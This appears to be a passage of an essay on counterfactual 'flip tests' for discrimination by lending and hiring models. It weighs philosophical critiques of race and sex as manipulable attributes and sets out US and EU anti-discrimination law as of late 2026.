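A decision can have several but-for causes. Suppose a woman was rejected, and either changing her recorded sex or adding four hours to her work week would have reversed the decision. The fact that her hours affected the decision does not refute the claim that her recorded sex did too.

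The test can also be too narrow, because it misses penalties that don't change the decision. Suppose a woman scores 0.30 and would score 0.35 as a man, with a cut-off of 0.50. The model lowers her score because of her sex, but she would be rejected either way. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, it can be enough that sex was "a motivating factor" among others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, cite this provision against the view that a direct causal effect captures what the statute forbids. If a court treated a score penalty as a motivating factor, this woman could have a claim, with the score difference as evidence, even though her decision did not flip.

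### Why critics reject the comparison

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that counterfactual tests rest on a mistaken idea of race. To imagine two people who differ only in race, a researcher has to reduce race to its signs, such as skin colour. If race is a social position, created by the way people and institutions treat those who bear the signs, changing a sign leaves most of race out of the comparison. Kohler-Hausmann considers the common practical objection, that nobody can change a person's race at the moment of a police stop, to be the wrong one. The comedian Eddie Murphy got round that difficulty in a television sketch by passing as a white man, and CV experiments get round it by using names.

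Kohler-Hausmann also argues that discrimination is a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes an act and evaluates it, as "cruel" does. Establishing discrimination therefore requires an account of the social practices that make up the category and a moral theory of fair treatment, and a causal effect cannot replace either. The prostate example supports at least the need for a moral theory, since the flip alone does not distinguish sensible medical advice from an unfair hiring decision.

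Hu and Kohler-Hausmann direct a related argument at causal models. Their example is the Berkeley admissions case, where the gap between men and women (44% against 35% accepted) vanished within departments. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents the case with an arrow from sex to admission and a second path through choice of department:

department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

Separating the two paths requires modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one equation without affecting the other. The analyst can then imagine sending every application to the mathematics department and changing the sex on the form from "male" to "female". Any resulting change in admissions is the direct effect of sex.

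Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of the things sex supposedly causes are part of what sex is as a social status. Suppose that being steered towards certain subjects is part of what it means to be a woman in some society. Then the first equation does not describe the effect of a separate trait, and removing the link would change what "woman" means in the second equation. Similarly, being unmarried does not cause a man to be a bachelor, so nobody can change one while holding the other fixed.

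Mossé and colleagues give the example of a tester who changes a candidate's race from Black to white but keeps the name "Jamal" and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution. The name and the degree no longer carry the same social meaning. Although this problem resembles that of the female husband, more data would not solve it. Even if a model has seen many of Howard's white graduates, the degree may still mean something different on their CVs.

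Kasirzadeh and Smart add that it can be hard to say which counterfactual person is most similar to the real one. In their example, Nora is Latina, earns $40,000 and fails to get a mortgage. The claim "If her income had been $60,000, she would have received the loan" is reasonably clear, but "If she had not been Latina" is unclear until we choose which alternative Nora to consider. She might have the same income and address, or she might have grown up in another neighbourhood and now earn more. Both resemble the real Nora in some respects, yet a lender could refuse the first and approve the second. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that social categories can usually be manipulated in this way, though they don't rule it out. They ask researchers who use counterfactuals to state their assumptions and value judgements.

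The critics wrongly describe counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race while everything else about the person stays the same. That is an attribute flip, whereas Kusner and colleagues also recompute the columns that race affects. The critics' main objection still holds, because somebody has to decide which columns those are.

### What a flip changes, if not a person

The simplest reply is that a flip test changes an entry in a table and does not require imagining a different Nora. A program's inputs are separate by design, so a tester can change one column and leave the others alone. Whether a model relies on its race column therefore does not depend on what race is. But showing that a model relies on a column does not by itself support a conclusion about people. In the German Credit dataset, for example, a model may rely heavily on a "sex" column that does not reliably record anyone's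 sex.

Other replies are meant to preserve the connection with race itself. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* (Weinberger, 2021) discusses Greiner and Rubin's proposal that the relevant cause is the decision-maker's perception of race. This fits the CV experiments, which test what an employer would have done if they had believed that the candidate belonged to another race. Weinberger objects that the proposal raises needless puzzles about how to manipulate a mental state, or what to do when several people make the decision. Those puzzles hardly arise for a classifier, because its input column takes the place of the perception.

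A deeper problem with the proposal is deciding what a perception of race includes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, consider a prosecutor who decides from a file whether to bring charges. Perceiving the suspect as Black may include assumptions about poverty or past crimes. If it does, a researcher who holds those assumptions fixed removes part of the effect under study, and must be relying on a moral view about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not object to empirical tests of discrimination, but they want researchers to state and defend such views.

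Software makes this problem easier to handle but doesn't remove it. A tester knows exactly which input changed, whereas nobody can list every belief that a file triggers in a prosecutor. But suppose a lender trains one model with columns for race and income and another with race alone. If incomes differ between the groups, the second model will probably use race partly as a substitute for income, so flipping race will change more of its decisions. Both flip rates correctly measure reliance on the race column, but they don't separate the use of race as a substitute for income from its other uses.

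Weinberger prefers to describe the CV experiments as manipulating a signal. Assigning names at random breaks the usual link between a candidate's race and name, but employers still read the name as if the link were intact, which is why the experiment is informative. A flip test works similarly. The model learned from rows in which the column recorded people's actual sex, and it applies what it learned to a row in which the tester chose the value. Weinberger adds that whether something counts as a signal of race depends on social facts and moral judgements as well as on causes.

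This account also helps to decide which counterfactual matters. Weinberger points out that when a candidate complains about a rejection last week, we are not asking what would have happened if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race, since she might then never have applied for the job. An attribute flip is therefore closer to her complaint than a causal model that reconstructs a different education and career. But Weinberger's proposal covers only cases in which an agent or institution detects a person's race. It leaves aside practices such as redlining, where lenders treat neighbourhoods differently without considering race explicitly.

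Sen and Wasow, whose work Weinberger also reviews, treat race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of elements, some of which an experiment can change. Researchers can then run experiments without manipulating race as a whole. Weinberger objects that this view gives no basis for deciding which elements belong in the bundle, and that a name on a CV is a signal of race rather than a part of it.

Mossé and colleagues keep the idea that race has constituents but describe it at two levels. Their analogy is a bird trained to peck at red objects. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, it does so because the object is crimson and also because it is red. Redness can be a cause even though nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade. An "alignment" assigns crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The two descriptions agree if changing crimson to cyan has the same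 effect on the bird as changing red to blue. In the same way, race can cause a decision through the lower-level attributes that constitute it, such as a name or a neighbourhood.

This answers the modularity objection, since it no longer matters that race cannot change while all its constituents stay fixed, but it leaves open what the constituents are. Among the four invented lenders, Lender 2 used only the proxy Z, while Lender 4 used Z and group membership A in opposite directions. If race consists of A alone, the flip rate is 0% for Lender 2 and 20% for Lender 4. If it consists of A and Z, the rate is 20% for Lender 2 and 4% for Lender 4. Which alignment is right cannot be determined from the data. Mossé and colleagues accept that the choice requires moral judgement, and see their framework's benefit as making that choice explicit enough to dispute.

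The lenders also show why a single "effect of race" may not exist. Mossé and colleagues suggest a looser version of their consistency condition, under which nearly all the constituents should have effects close to the average. Lender 3 meets this condition because A and Z each raise the cut-off by 0.1. Lender 4 does not, because A lowers the cut-off by 0.2 and Z raises it by 0.2, while the average effect is zero.

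None of the objections undermines the finding that changing a recorded attribute changed a decision. This shows that the model treats two otherwise identical records differently, and in hiring or lending, anyone who defends such a model has a heavy burden of justification. The critics are right, however, that the flip rate does not measure the amount of discrimination. In their replies, Weinberger and Mossé and colleagues concede more on this point than they refute, because they also need moral judgements to connect a changed signal or constituent with discrimination.

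### Direct and indirect discrimination

Lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in the US, means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, arises when a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The US Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 employment case.

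Flips are mainly relevant to direct discrimination. A zero flip rate does not rule out indirect discrimination, because proxies can still produce a gap between groups. Lender 2 approved 48% of one group and 32% of the other, so the lower rate was two-thirds of the higher one. If an employer selected job applicants at those rates, the ratio would generally be treated as evidence of adverse impact under federal hiring guidelines from 1978, which set the threshold at four-fifths. The employer would then have to justify the selection rule, and a flip test cannot show whether the rule predicts job performance.

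Zero flips do not rule out direct discrimination either. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a lender discriminates intentionally if it chooses a neutral criterion because it expects the criterion to correlate with a protected characteristic. It cites the Supreme Court's example of an employer who targets workers with a particular pension status on the assumption that they are older. Flipping age would not change any of that employer's decisions, so evidence of discrimination would have to come from records of why the employer chose the criterion.

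Flipping a different column can help with an indirect claim. According to the Justice Department's June 2026 summary of its position on employment, claimants must show that a specific practice directly caused the unequal outcomes and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. Flipping Z changes 20% of Lender 2's decisions, so Z is a possible cause of the gap. The claimant could then look for a model without Z that predicts equally well.

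Efforts to reduce one kind of discrimination can increase the other. Lender 4 has a small gap only because it gives the disadvantaged group a lower cut-off, and a court might regard that as disparate treatment. This conflict is also central to the US government's recent case against disparate-impact rules, which it says push employers towards race-based decisions.

### US law in late 2026

Federal policy changed first, when an executive order of April 2025 called for eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to a letter from Representative Scott, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on discrimination at work, announced in September 2025 that it would end investigations based solely on disparate impact.

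The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The Bureau argued that the statute lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other cases, and that the test rested only on congressional reports. The Office of Legal Counsel reached the same conclusion on 12 June in its advice to the Federal Trade Commission.

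The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have sued to overturn it, but Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. Written arguments are scheduled to run until 12 January 2027. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, so the court will decide for itself what the Act means.

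The rule does not remove disparate-impact claims from all lending. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act permits these claims, and that Act covers many residential mortgages. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the rule will mainly affect areas such as credit cards, personal loans and car finance. State laws that recognise disparate impact also remain in force. A credit-card lender with no flips and a large gap between groups may therefore face little risk from federal regulators, while a mortgage lender with the same results could still face a federal claim.

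Title VII expressly provides for disparate-impact claims in employment. Congress has not amended the law, but the government has changed its interpretation. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, published on 9 June 2026, argues that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they base liability on effects alone. Under this interpretation, the law covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

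This opinion guides federal agencies, but workers can still sue for disparate impact, as an employment lawyer points out in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the disparate impact provisions protect applicants from AI hiring tools that create unfair barriers. Burrows formerly chaired the EEOC, whose current leadership has welcomed the opinion.

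The EEOC also plans to withdraw the 1978 hiring guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent its proposal to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the June opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Replacing those tests with flip tests would be a mistake, because private and state claims can still depend on differences between groups, and even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a disparate impact may sometimes suggest intentional discrimination.

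### EU law

EU legislation prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 defines direct discrimination as treating a person less favourably than another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation" because of racial or ethnic origin. Because of the words "would be", a claimant can compare their treatment with that of a hypothetical person. A counterfactual row could describe that person, but a court would still have to accept that the two situations are comparable.

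Under the directive, an apparently neutral criterion is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Lender 2 would have to meet that standard even though its flip rate is zero. Other directives define indirect discrimination similarly for sex and, in employment, for age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. In access to services such as loans, the EU's equal-treatment directives cover race and sex but not age, so a flip on the age column has a different legal significance for a lender than for an employer.

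Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the defendant has to prove that none occurred. A flip in the claimant's own record could be such a fact. Statistical accuracy is not always a defence. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of actuarial data. Even if using sex helped an insurance model covered by that ruling predict claims more accurately, its flips would still be evidence of unlawful treatment.
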